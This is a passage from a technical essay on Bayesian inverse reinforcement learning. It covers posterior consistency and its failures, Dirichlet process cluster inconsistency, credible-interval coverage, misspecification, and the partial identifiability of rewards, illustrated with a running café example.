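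Comparisons have such a bound when rewards are bounded. If no two options differ by more than 2 in reward, an error in the choice probability produces an error at most about 10 times as large in the reward difference. This worsens the constant but not the rate. If options can differ by 8, the factor is about 3,000, because choice probabilities barely change once a preference is strong. A person who prefers the café by 7 picks it 99.91% of the time, and one who prefers it by 8 picks it 99.97% of the time, so it is easy to detect that both prefer the café but hard to measure how strongly.

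Planning makes the inverse problem harder. Suppose the learner sees only the choices Ana makes at home, with γ = 0.9. An error of 0.01 in the estimated value of setting out could come from an error of 0.08 in a reward 20 steps away, or of 1.9 in a reward 50 steps away. If rewards can be any distance away, a stability bound holds only if the prior restricts how large distant rewards can be. If two rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, the data can't distinguish them under any prior.

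### A theorem for Bayesian IRL

Mandyam and colleagues describe their result for KD-BIRL as the first guarantee of posterior contraction for a Bayesian IRL algorithm. They cite the GP methods of Levine and colleagues and of Qiao and Beling as earlier work. Two searches of arXiv found no consistency theorem for a GP or DP prior over rewards in IRL. The searches did not cover econometric choice models, where related theorems may exist.

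KD-BIRL learns the likelihood from training tasks in which the demonstrator's reward is already known. For a candidate reward R, it estimates the probability of a state and action as

P̂(s, a | R) = Σ_j K((s, a), (s_j, a_j)) K′(R, R_j) / Σ_j K′(R, R_j)

The sums run over the training examples, and the weights K and K′ fall as their two arguments move apart. The estimate is therefore high if demonstrators with rewards similar to R often did something similar to a in states similar to s. Mandyam and colleagues prove that it converges to the true likelihood as the number of training examples grows without limit, provided the training rewards adequately cover the space of rewards and the true likelihood is smooth. The likelihood is not smooth if a demonstrator always takes the best action, because her behaviour changes abruptly wherever two actions tie.

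Their consistency theorem then has three main assumptions:

- The possible rewards form a compact set in a finite-dimensional space, meaning a closed set with bounded values.
- The prior has KL support at the true reward.
- Both the training examples and the new person's demonstrations grow without limit.

Under these assumptions, the posterior probability that a reward predicts nearly the same behaviour as the true one goes to 1. The proof groups rewards that predict identical behaviour, uses compactness to show that tests between the groups exist, and applies Schwartz's theorem. The posterior therefore converges to the group containing the true reward, but may not identify that reward within it. Mandyam and colleagues note that the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

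KD-BIRL has a nonparametric likelihood but a parametric prior over rewards, which was uniform or Gaussian over a fixed number of values in the experiments. It therefore addresses errors in the behavioural model, and how well it protects against them depends on the training data. If the training set stops growing, the estimated likelihood stays slightly wrong, and more demonstrations from the new person can make the posterior confident in a slightly wrong reward.

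The experiments used far fewer training rewards than the theorem requires. In a grid of four cells with a reward in one of them, KD-BIRL was given demonstrations for two other rewards. Its posterior was more concentrated around the truth than the posteriors from Ramachandran and Amir's method and from AVRIL, a faster approximate method. In a grid of 25 cells, KD-BIRL was given three training rewards. Its posterior mean led to the rewarding corner but was wrong about some other cells.

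The harder test was a simulator of sepsis treatment, where 46 measurements describe a patient. KD-BIRL used four training rewards to help infer a fifth. Across four versions of the task, acting on its inferred rewards generally lost less value than acting on AVRIL's when there were fewer than 1,000 examples from the new task. A version of AVRIL whose prior came from the training rewards gave much more variable results. These experiments suggest that known rewards from similar tasks can reduce the amount of new data needed, but with only four training rewards, they do not test the theorem's convergence result.

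*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, training a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. It proves that, with unlimited data, the model's predictions lead to policies that are optimal given the remaining uncertainty. As with KD-BIRL, someone must already have solved the value-learning problem for the training examples.

Like GPs, kernel density estimates need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. For the sepsis task and a 100-cell grid, Mandyam and colleagues therefore made the reward a weighted sum of two or three features. They assume these features capture everything relevant about a state and action, so the model could again be missing a feature that matters.

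## When do the convergence theorems fail?

A prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead a learner to the wrong answer, however much data it collects. Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) proved this for a die with infinitely many faces. For any wrong distribution over the faces, there is such a prior whose posterior converges to it. This cannot happen with finitely many faces, but when there are infinitely many, most have never come up after any finite number of rolls, so the learner's beliefs about them come from the prior. If the prior is badly wrong about the rare faces, the data may never correct it.

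### Reasonable priors with wrong limits

Freedman built his priors to fail, and many Bayesians replied that nobody would use them. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), Diaconis and Freedman therefore examined priors that practising statisticians had proposed. According to *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015), statisticians had until then believed that most priors work well.

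Suppose Ana wants her coffee at ten, but the buses bring her to the café about 30 minutes early or 30 minutes late, equally often. The learner models each arrival time as her preferred time plus a random error. It assumes the errors are symmetric around zero and gives their distribution a symmetrised Dirichlet process prior. The base distribution is Cauchy with a scale of 10 minutes (a bell curve with very heavy tails).

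A DP learns the shape of a distribution from repeated values, but no two arrivals happen at exactly the same moment. The posterior for Ana's preferred time is therefore close to what the learner would get by assuming Cauchy errors from the start. Let θ be the preferred time, in tens of minutes after ten o'clock. The likelihood of one early and one late arrival is then proportional to 1 divided by

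(1 + (3 − θ)²)(1 + (3 + θ)²)

This product is 100 at θ = 0 and falls to its minimum of 36 at θ = ±2.83. Ten early and ten late arrivals therefore favour either 9:32 or 10:28 over ten o'clock by about 27,000 to one. One extra late arrival favours 10:28 over 9:32 by about 34 to one. As a result, the learner is usually sure of one wrong time and switches to the other when the balance of early and late buses changes. The plain average of the arrival times would have converged to ten o'clock.

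Diaconis and Freedman's own error distribution is smooth and has a third peak at zero, but the argument is the same. The example violates Schwartz's KL support condition because every draw from a DP puts all its probability on a countable set of points, so its KL divergence from a smooth true distribution is infinite.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives an even simpler case. Suppose the learner asks people in Ana's town how much they would pay for a coffee, to the last fraction of a penny, and gives the distribution of answers a DP prior whose base distribution H is a guess at that distribution. The concentration α determines how many observations H counts for. With α fixed at 1, H would have a weight of only 1/1,001 after 1,000 answers. But the designer doesn't know how much to trust H, so she puts an exponential prior with mean 1 on α.

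No two people give the same answer. For three people, the Chinese restaurant process assigns this outcome a probability of 1/6 if α is 1 and 0.60 if α is 5, so the lack of repeats is evidence for a large α. With the exponential prior on α, the estimate of α grows in proportion to the number of people, and the posterior converges to a mixture with 32% of the weight on H and 68% on the true distribution. If the prior's mean is 10, the weight on H rises to 66%. With a half-Cauchy prior, the posterior converges to H whatever the data are. With a half-normal prior, which has lighter tails, it converges to the true distribution.

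Putting the DP on hidden parameters instead of on the observations avoids this problem. The models of Ana's and Ben's walks avoid it this way, since each reward gives every action some probability.

Neutral-looking priors can also fail when there are many features. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied numerical responses that depend on an unlimited list of yes-or-no features. Their prior mixes models that use only the first k features, for different values of k. The posterior is consistent for every possible function if the priors inside each model are standard normal, but it is usually inconsistent if they are flat.

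In their 1986 paper, Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". As a practical check, they suggested inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each and seeing whether it is acceptable. A designer who tried this with two clusters of arrival times would find the problem before Ana got on a bus.

### Clusters that correspond to nobody

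A DP mixture can predict behaviour well and still get the number of types wrong. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, fit a DP mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 to data from a single standard normal, so the right number of clusters is one. With α = 1, they prove that the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the amount of data grows.

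The reason is how the Chinese restaurant process seats customers. For three customers, it gives a probability of 1/3 to one shared table and a total of 1/2 to the three groupings in which one customer sits alone. For n customers, the groupings in which one customer sits alone and the rest share a table have a total probability n/(n − 1) times that of a single table. Giving one typical observation its own cluster hardly worsens the fit, so the posterior always gives some probability to a cluster of one. Splitting off two, three or four observations adds terms proportional to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the sum of this series grows without limit.

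The predictions are still good because the extra clusters have very little weight. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior converges to the true distribution of the data, often at nearly the best possible rate. But adding a component of negligible weight to a mixture barely changes its distribution, so the posterior can converge to the true distribution without converging to the true number of components.

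*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013), a longer paper by the same researchers, extends the result to many other models with a fixed α. For example, it applies when the base distribution is continuous and the data come from a discrete family in which some outcome is possible under every parameter. This includes fixed-length demonstrations in a finite environment under the Boltzmann rule, because every possible path then has positive probability under every reward. A DP learner with a fixed α that watches two types of walker will therefore never become certain that there are two.

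A designer should be careful about reading clusters as distinct human goals. If a cluster contains only one or two demonstrations, its reward comes mostly from the base distribution, and perhaps nobody in Ana's town has it. Many researchers discard tiny clusters, but this could also discard the data from the town's only wheelchair user. Miller and Harrison add that discarding clusters abandons the DP model, and they leave open whether it gives the right number of clusters.

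A prior on α can correct the number of clusters in some cases, although it caused the failure in Linero's example. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with such a prior, the posterior converges to the true number of clusters if each component has a bounded range and the ranges don't overlap. The data push α towards 0, so new clusters become steadily less probable. The theorem doesn't cover types of people under the Boltzmann rule, because anyone might take any path and the types therefore overlap completely.

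Another repair is to use a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. This recovers the right number if the shape of each component is exactly right. However, Cai, Campbell and Broderick prove in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) that if the shapes are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to 0 as the data grow. Their theorem assumes that mixtures with enough components can approximate the truth, and it covers common families such as Gaussians. In gene expression data, the posterior looked concentrated at each sample size, but it kept moving to higher numbers of components as they added data. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) contains a similar warning about its own method.

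Cai and colleagues' theorem applies to demonstrations only by analogy, but the analogy is worrying. Nobody follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, and a learner can fit the deviations by adding extra types. The number of goals it finds may then depend more on how much data it has than on how many goals people have.

### Credible intervals that miss the truth

A learner that doesn't know the exact reward might use credible intervals to judge how wrong its estimate could be. Under standard conditions, a 95% credible interval from a correct model with a fixed number of parameters contains the truth in about 95% of large samples. Credible intervals from infinite-dimensional models often don't achieve this coverage, even when the posterior is consistent.

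Suppose a learner writes Ana's reward as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, and measures the size of each wave with a standard error of 1/√n. Its prior for the size of wave i is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/i². The true size is 1/i, so her reward is rougher than a typical draw from the prior. The table compares the actual error with the radius of a 95% credible ball, which is centered at the posterior mean and contains 95% of the posterior probability.

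| Sample size n | Typical distance from posterior mean to truth | Radius of the credible ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.091 | 0.0012 |

Both columns go to zero, so the posterior is consistent. But the error is about 7 times the radius in the first row and almost 80 times in the second. A machine that asks for help only when its credible ball is large would stop asking far too early.

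Dennis Cox showed in 1993 that a matching prior doesn't fully solve the problem. He studied regression with a Gaussian prior and drew the true function from that prior. At any given sample size, 95% credible sets have exactly 95% coverage when averaged over such draws. But for almost every function drawn, coverage falls arbitrarily close to zero again and again as the sample size grows.

In 2015, Botond Szabó, Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten showed that when a prior's smoothness is chosen from the data, credible balls enlarged by a constant factor have good coverage for functions with "polished tails". Roughly, these are functions whose fine detail is not much larger than their coarser detail would suggest. Choosing the smoothness from the data speeds up convergence but makes the balls unreliable for some functions. If Ana's reward looks smooth at the scales the data can resolve but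 has sharp changes at finer scales, the learner will choose a smooth prior and report a ball that is too small.

The Pitman-Yor process, a relative of the DP that produces more small clusters, has a similar problem. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) shows that its posterior can be consistent for discrete data but have a bias that shrinks too slowly. In simulations, coverage could be arbitrarily low without a correction for this bias.

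### A large space with the wrong noise

All the failures described so far can occur even when the likelihood is correct, except the failure of finite mixtures whose components have the wrong shape. If the likelihood is wrong, the model may not contain the true distribution of the data, even if the prior covers every possible reward.

Suppose Ana values the café at 4, the square at 1 and the park at 0, and she answers by the Bradley-Terry rule except that a tenth of her answers are random clicks. She picks the café over the park 93.4% of the time, from which the learner would infer a difference in value of 2.65. Her choices between the café and the square imply a difference of 2.28, and those between the square and the park imply 0.89. The last two differences add up to 3.17 instead of 2.65, so no reward function fits all three.

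As with a missing feature, we would expect the posterior to settle on the reward closest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 theorem guarantees this if the prior gives enough probability to nearby models and suitable tests can separate the closest model from the others. Some errors are harmless, though. For example, they show that regression that assumes normal noise can still find the right function when the real noise isn't normal, as long as it averages zero and has light enough tails.

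Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that these theorems need much stronger conditions than the theorems for correct models do. They simulated a regression in which the conditions matter, where the response depends on 4 of 50 possible inputs, plus noise. A coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary or "easy", and at an easy point every input and the response are zero. The learner assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, but its best available model still has the right 4 inputs and the right coefficients.

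Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the noise model was correct. But when the data included the easy points, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model until roughly 100 observations. It also put most of its weight on models with too many inputs and was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50.

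The complex models win because their average assigns high probability to the data, even though it predicts the response poorly. Many sets of coefficients give the same prediction when every input is zero and different predictions elsewhere. Their average therefore imitates noise that is low at the easy points and high at the others, which no single model in the space can represent.

This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards extra features, which came from simulations where only the list of features was wrong. If the noise model is also wrong, a wider space can make the learner worse for a long time. Something similar might happen if the learner assumes a constant β but Ana chooses carefully on quiet mornings and carelessly when she is in a hurry. However, Grünwald and van Ommen used numerical responses and describe their setup as "evilly chosen", so it is unclear how often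 this would happen with real choices.

Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η P(R)

With η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. With η = 0.4, 100 observations count as 40. *Frequentist Guarantees of Distributed (Non)-Bayesian Inference* (Wu and Uribe, 2023) derives the same kind of update from a trade-off between explaining a new observation and staying close to the previous belief.

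Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm learns η from the data. For each candidate η, it predicts each observation from the earlier ones. It scores each model's prediction separately and then averages the scores, whereas ordinary Bayesian prediction would average the predictions and score the result. A match to the noise that arises only from combining the models' predictions therefore doesn't improve the score. The algorithm chooses the η with the best total score. In one simulation, it chose about 0.4 and needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, as one would expect when half the data points are uninformative. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method failed badly.

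A theorem by Grünwald guarantees that SafeBayes converges to the closest model if the learner averages its posteriors over time and no observation can be more than a fixed number of times as likely under one model as under another. The second condition is hard to meet in regression but easy to meet with comparisons. If no two options differ by more than 2 in reward, no answer can be more than 7.4 times as likely under one reward as under another. SafeBayes could therefore help a preference learner settle on the closest reward sooner, but in the example of the random clicks even the closest reward is wrong.

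### Brittleness

In papers published from 2013 onwards, Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved that, for continuous data, an arbitrarily small change to a prior and model can produce almost any posterior conclusion. They measured the size of the change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

Suppose a learner is estimating how long Ana likes to stay at the café, and it times ten of her visits to the nearest millionth of an hour. Each value of a parameter θ between 0 and 1 gives a distribution of visit lengths, with a density that never exceeds 5. Now suppose we change the distribution for every θ below 0.99 by removing the probability in a window a millionth of an hour wide around each recorded time and spreading it over other times. This moves at most 10 × 5 × 0.000001, or 0.00005, of the probability in any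 distribution. But every θ below 0.99 now gives the recorded data a probability of zero, so the posterior puts all its probability on values of θ of at least 0.99.

There is good reason not to expect the worst case in practice, because anyone writing down this model would need to know the ten times in advance. But this doesn't fully answer the theorem, which concerns what a designer can justify. No realistic amount of checking could show that a model is accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere.

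Another reply is to use a stricter measure of closeness, such as KL divergence. Removing the windows makes the KL divergence from the original model to the altered one infinite, so the two are not close by this measure. This protects Bayesian inference only if the designer has some reason to believe that her model is close to the truth in KL divergence.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan themselves found that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and this is the most useful reply for value learning. If rewards differ by at most 2, each answer to a comparison has a probability of at least about 12%. Changing every choice probability by up to 0.00005 then changes the likelihood of 1,000 answers by a factor of at most about 1.5. This bound requires the change to be small for every pair of options. If it only has to be small on average over a continuous range of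 options, someone could make large changes at exactly the pairs that the learner asked about.

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson designed the coarsened posterior for models that are only approximately right. It conditions on the model having produced data with a distribution similar to that of the observed data, whereas Bayes' rule normally conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. The missing windows barely change the distribution of visit lengths, so they would barely change the coarsened posterior.

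The exact calculation is usually difficult. If the designer measures similarity by KL divergence and gives the allowed distance an exponential prior with mean 1/a, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

η = a / (a + n)

The n observations then count as only a·n / (a + n) observations, which never exceeds a. This approximation no longer protects against the missing windows, because any positive power of zero is zero. It does help with the number of clusters. In Miller and Dunson's simulations with slightly misshapen components, the ordinary posterior added clusters as the data grew, but the coarsened one did not.

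Tempering and coarsening can stop a learner from becoming too confident, but they cannot correct how it interprets a hidden reward. In the earlier example, where half the cafés are crowded and the learner models only coffee, its 95% interval for the coffee weight after 10,000 choices is −0.04 to 0.04, although the true weight is 1. With a = 100, the choices count as 99 and the interval widens to about −0.39 to 0.39, which still excludes the true weight. To include it, the designer would have to set a to about 15, and the learner would then learn almost nothing from the 10,000 choices. The interval would still be centred on 0, because the likelihood still attributes Ana's dislike of crowds to coffee.

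## How much about a reward can behaviour reveal?

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right, the prior covers the true reward and the data are unlimited, a learner may still be unable to find out what a person wants. This is because two different rewards can give every action the same probability in every state. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning that behaviour can only narrow it down to a set of rewards. This is why a learner could not tell from Ana's mornings whether she came for her friend or for the coffee.

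### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe these sets by the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged. Their reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state s, action a and next state s′.

Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward with

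R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a hypothetical world with two states, a person can stay or move to the other state. Every reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for state 1 and 10 for state 2.

| Step | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from state 1 to state 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Move from state 2 to state 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

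Under the new reward, a Boltzmann-rational person acts just as she would if nothing mattered to her, even though the reward seems to describe someone who is eager to reach state 2, mildly dislikes being there and hates to leave. Moving to state 2 earns 9, but staying there earns −1 at every later step, and those discounted penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Going to state 2 and staying there is therefore worth 0, the same as never leaving state 1. From state 2, every plan is worth −10. Both actions are equally good in each state, so she picks each half the time. In general, the potential that a path adds when it enters a state cancels when it leaves, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can affect that.

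Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible transitions but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Suppose a bus from Ana's home goes to the café or the library with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the ride to the café and 0 for the ride to the library have the same average as 0 and 2, or −98 and 100, so she boards equally often in all three cases. Redistribution can also give an impossible transition any reward.

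Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.

| Change | Boltzmann behaviour, β known | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling | Different | Same |

Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and redistribution, alone or combined, are the only changes to a reward that leave Boltzmann behaviour the same when β is known. Doubling the rewards makes a person choose the better action more reliably, so behaviour also reveals the reward's scale, unless the learner has to infer β as well. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the ranking of policies by expected total reward in the given environment. Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, redistribution leaves the values unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same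 factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that requiring two rewards to rank policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to have the same optimal policies.

A person who never makes mistakes reveals much less. If Ana always walks to the square, the learner knows that she prefers that direction but not by how much. Occasional walks to the park would show how close the two options are. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy answers to comparisons can likewise reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, but they warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. Much of what the learner seems to learn about the strength of Ana's preferences therefore comes from the behavioural model it assumes.

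### What the data leave to the prior

Rewards that give the same choice probabilities also have the same likelihood, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For two such rewards, the likelihoods in Bayes' rule cancel:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

If the zero reward is three times as probable as the shaped one under the prior, it is still three times as probable after a million steps. More generally, the learner can use the data to infer which set of equivalent rewards contains the true one, but the relative probabilities within that set stay the same as in the prior.

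Suppose the learner puts an independent standard normal prior on the reward for each of the four steps in the two-state world, and unlimited data show the person choosing evenly in both states. The posterior standard deviation of the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 falls only from 1 to 0.87. With a prior twice as wide, it would fall only from 2 to 1.73. The credible interval for this reward therefore depends more on the designer's assumptions than on the person's behaviour.

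Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much is left open. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which the person expects to keep choosing noisily. With β = 1, one can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward for states and actions will produce both those values and the observed behaviour π:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

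Behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. In a town with 100 places and four actions in each, the reward has 400 numbers. The choice probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four in each place must add up to 1. If the reward can also depend on where an action leads, it has 40,000 numbers, and behaviour still supplies only 300.

A narrower prior hides this ambiguity. If the reward can depend only on the current state, only constant rewards fit evenly split choices in the two-state world. The learner then becomes certain that the person cares about nothing there, which is wrong if her true reward is the one in the table. A prior that allows a reward for each step includes the truth, but how much weight the truth ends up with depends on the designer. The drawback of nonparametric priors is that they rule out fewer rewards, so more depends on the designer's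 assumptions, and full support does not reduce that dependence.

### When the ambiguity matters

None of this does any harm if the machine acts in the environment where it learned, with the same discount rate. Setting every v(s) to 0 in the formula above leaves log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using this as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. In the first example of Ana's town, a coffee lover walks to the square 83.5% of the time. The logarithms for the square and the park are −0.18 and −1.80. They differ by 1.62, exactly as her Q-values do, so this reward ranks her options correctly even though it is not defined in terms of coffee.

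The guarantee no longer holds if the discount rate changes. Suppose γ falls to 0.5 in the two-state world. The old data can't distinguish zero reward from the shaped reward, but the two now predict different behaviour. Someone with zero reward still chooses evenly. Under the shaped reward, going to state 2 and staying there is now worth 9 − 1 = 8, because the later penalties count for less, and the person moves there 98% of the time.

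A learned reward can also mislead when the dynamics change. Suppose a fence goes up, so that trying to leave state 1 now fails. If the learner attached the 9 to setting out, it expects 9 for every failed attempt, or 90 in total. It could instead attach the 9 to arriving in state 2. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics if the shaping depends on the transition that actually happens. But then the learner needs a reward for trying to leave state 1 and staying there. That was impossible before the fence, so the data contain no evidence about it.

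Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards depend on the next state, any expected rewards for the states and actions whose dynamics have changed can be matched by some reward function that also fits all the old behaviour perfectly. If Ana's bus starts going only to the library, for example, boarding it could be worth 0, 2 or 100.

### Different situations and better questions

Seeing how a person acts in a second situation can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward but have different discount rates or face different dynamics. If the two situations differ in the right way, their behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: the paper points out that identification fails if one shaping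 in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same new reward. (Adding a constant to every reward always passes unnoticed.)

Suppose either the café is worth 2 to Ana or seeing her friend in the square is worth 1.8, and everything else is worth 0. Both rewards predict that she walks to the square 83.5% of the time when γ is 0.9.

| Situation | Walks to the square if she wants coffee | If she wants to see her friend |
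|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, path to the café open | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| γ = 0.5, path to the café open | 62% | 71% |
| γ = 0.9, path to the café closed | 50% | 83.5% |

An impatient coffee lover gives up sooner than an impatient friend, because the café is farther away. Closing the path is even more informative, as long as Ana knows about it before she sets out.

The two situations also have to differ enough. With discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5, if both estimates of the difference in value between the square and the park are off by 0.01, the estimated reward for coffee can shift by at most 0.08. With rates of 0.9 and 0.89, it can shift by 2.2, which is more than the coffee is worth. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their general result needs a well-conditioned system of equations in practice. The result also requires that the reward be the same in both situations and that the learner know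 both discount rates. If Ana wants coffee only on cold mornings and the path closes in summer, combining the data will mislead the learner.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also starts from the free number per state and treats a second expert as a way to remove it. Cao and colleagues report that earlier work on perfectly optimal people needed suitably chosen environments, and that it identified rewards that depend only on the state up to scale and a constant, but no further.

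A deadline can help the learner tell rewards apart within a single environment. Suppose the person in the two-state world has two steps left and the learner knows that nothing afterwards matters to her. If she is in state 1 for her last step, she moves to state 2 half the time under the zero reward and 99.99% of the time under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in any deterministic environment if the person can stay where she starts, can reach every state within d moves and has at least d + 1 steps. The reward must not change as the deadline approaches.

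The learner can also ask the person to compare fragments of paths. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between fragments of every length would identify the reward of every possible transition. For example, the learner could ask whether she would rather take one step to state 2 or spend one step in state 1. But she has to judge the step by its own reward and ignore where it leads, which may not come naturally. If she compares only complete paths from a fixed starting point, shaping again makes no difference to her answers.

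### Anchors and normalisations

Economists have long faced this problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people make a series of choices with later consequences. They usually solve it with a normalisation, an extra assumption that picks one reward from each equivalent set. The simplest normalisation fixes the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. For example, an economist might assume that doing nothing always has a reward of 0. Other normalisations require the rewards in each state to add up to 0, or fix the long-run value of a reference policy.

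Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all of these work for the same reason. If the analyst knows the average reward of some reference policy in every state, behaviour determines the rest of the reward. The analyst could get that average from data if someone has measured the rewards of a few actions directly.

An anchor chosen by convention can easily be wrong. In the two-state world, setting the reward for staying to 0 selects the zero reward. If the person's actual reward for staying in state 2 is −1, the anchor is false, but the fit is still perfect and no amount of behaviour will reveal the error. The choice of anchor doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, but it does affect predictions for a new discount rate, where those from the zero reward and the shaped reward differ by 48 percentage points.

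In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to use a learned reward in a new environment. They have to fix a normalisation before the problem is well defined. They compare two methods. One estimates the reward first and plugs it into the new planning problem, so errors in the estimate carry over directly. The other solves both problems together, which cancels the leading effect of one source of error in the estimated reward. The gain in precision is worthwhile, but it does not make the normalisation any more likely to be true.

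### Estimating only what behaviour determines

A learner can avoid normalisation by estimating quantities that are the same for every equivalent reward. In work first released in December 2025, Van der Laan and colleagues do this without assuming a fixed form for the reward. Such methods are semiparametric, meaning that the unknown function can have almost any shape but the target is a single number.

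They first estimate the choice probabilities with a flexible method and take their logarithms. They then use these to estimate the target, such as the difference in value between two policies, and add a correction that removes the leading effect of errors in the first step. In simulations with 10,000 observed sequences, the correction cut the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for one target and from 0.064 to 0.009 for another. The 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 97% and 94% of the time, though coverage was as low as 90% in smaller samples. These intervals were much more reliable than the credible balls for Ana's reward, which missed the truth by many times their radius.

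The error in the target shrinks like 1/√n, as it would in a model with a fixed number of parameters. This rate requires the error in the estimated log-probabilities to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Even the best method can guarantee that only if the smoothness α is more than half the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, α must be above 10, which is a strong assumption about human choices. Semiparametric methods therefore reduce the curse of dimensionality but don't remove it.

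Van der Laan and colleagues also analysed 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor during the first three days. For comparison, they estimated individual rewards, fixing the reward for working without seeing a doctor at 0.

| Assumed discount rate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
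|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value if early visits are impossible | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reward for missing work without seeing a doctor, at the start of an illness | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The change in value hardly depends on the assumed discount rate, but the individual reward grows almost fivefold. An analyst who reported only the second row for one discount rate would falsely appear to have measured how much people like a day off.

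The change in value is positive, so removing an option appears to make people better off. This is because the calculation leaves out the random part of each option's appeal. If that part is error, the restriction prevents pointless visits. If it reflects real reasons that the survey did not record, a person who chooses well cannot benefit from having fewer options. Both interpretations imply the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from behaviour which is correct.

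Sometimes behaviour does not determine even the one number of interest. In *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a population will choose from a set of options nobody has faced, allowing its preferences to have any distribution. The data usually give only lower and upper bounds on these predictions.

Suppose half of Ana's town chooses the park over the café, and a second, identical café opens. If everyone is indifferent, the park's share falls to a third. If half the town always wants the park and the other half always wants coffee, the park's share stays at a half. With other mixtures, it can be anything in between. A Dirichlet process prior would alone determine where in this range the posterior settles.

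Scheid and colleagues show how to estimate the two bounds and, under some conditions, their sampling error. They also prove that any value between the bounds can be produced with at most two more types than the number of restrictions the data impose. But the learner still has to search over every possible type. If it considers only a grid of preferences, it may miss the most extreme ones and report a range that is too narrow. In the café example, a learner whose grid left out people with very strong preferences would never find the town where the park keeps half its visitors.

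## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong?

When the behavioural model is wrong, a flexible reward function can fit the model's errors as if they were preferences. For example, if Ana goes to a café out of habit, a Gaussian process could treat her visits as evidence that she prefers it. The learned reward then predicts her behaviour well but misrepresents what she wants.

### Why almost any behaviour looks rational

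Suppose a person follows a policy π that gives every action some probability, for whatever reason. Pick any β above 0 and let

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β

Then exp(β Q(s, a)) equals π(a | s), and these numbers already add up to 1 in each state, so the Boltzmann rule with these Q-values reproduces π exactly. To find a reward that has these Q-values, subtract the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

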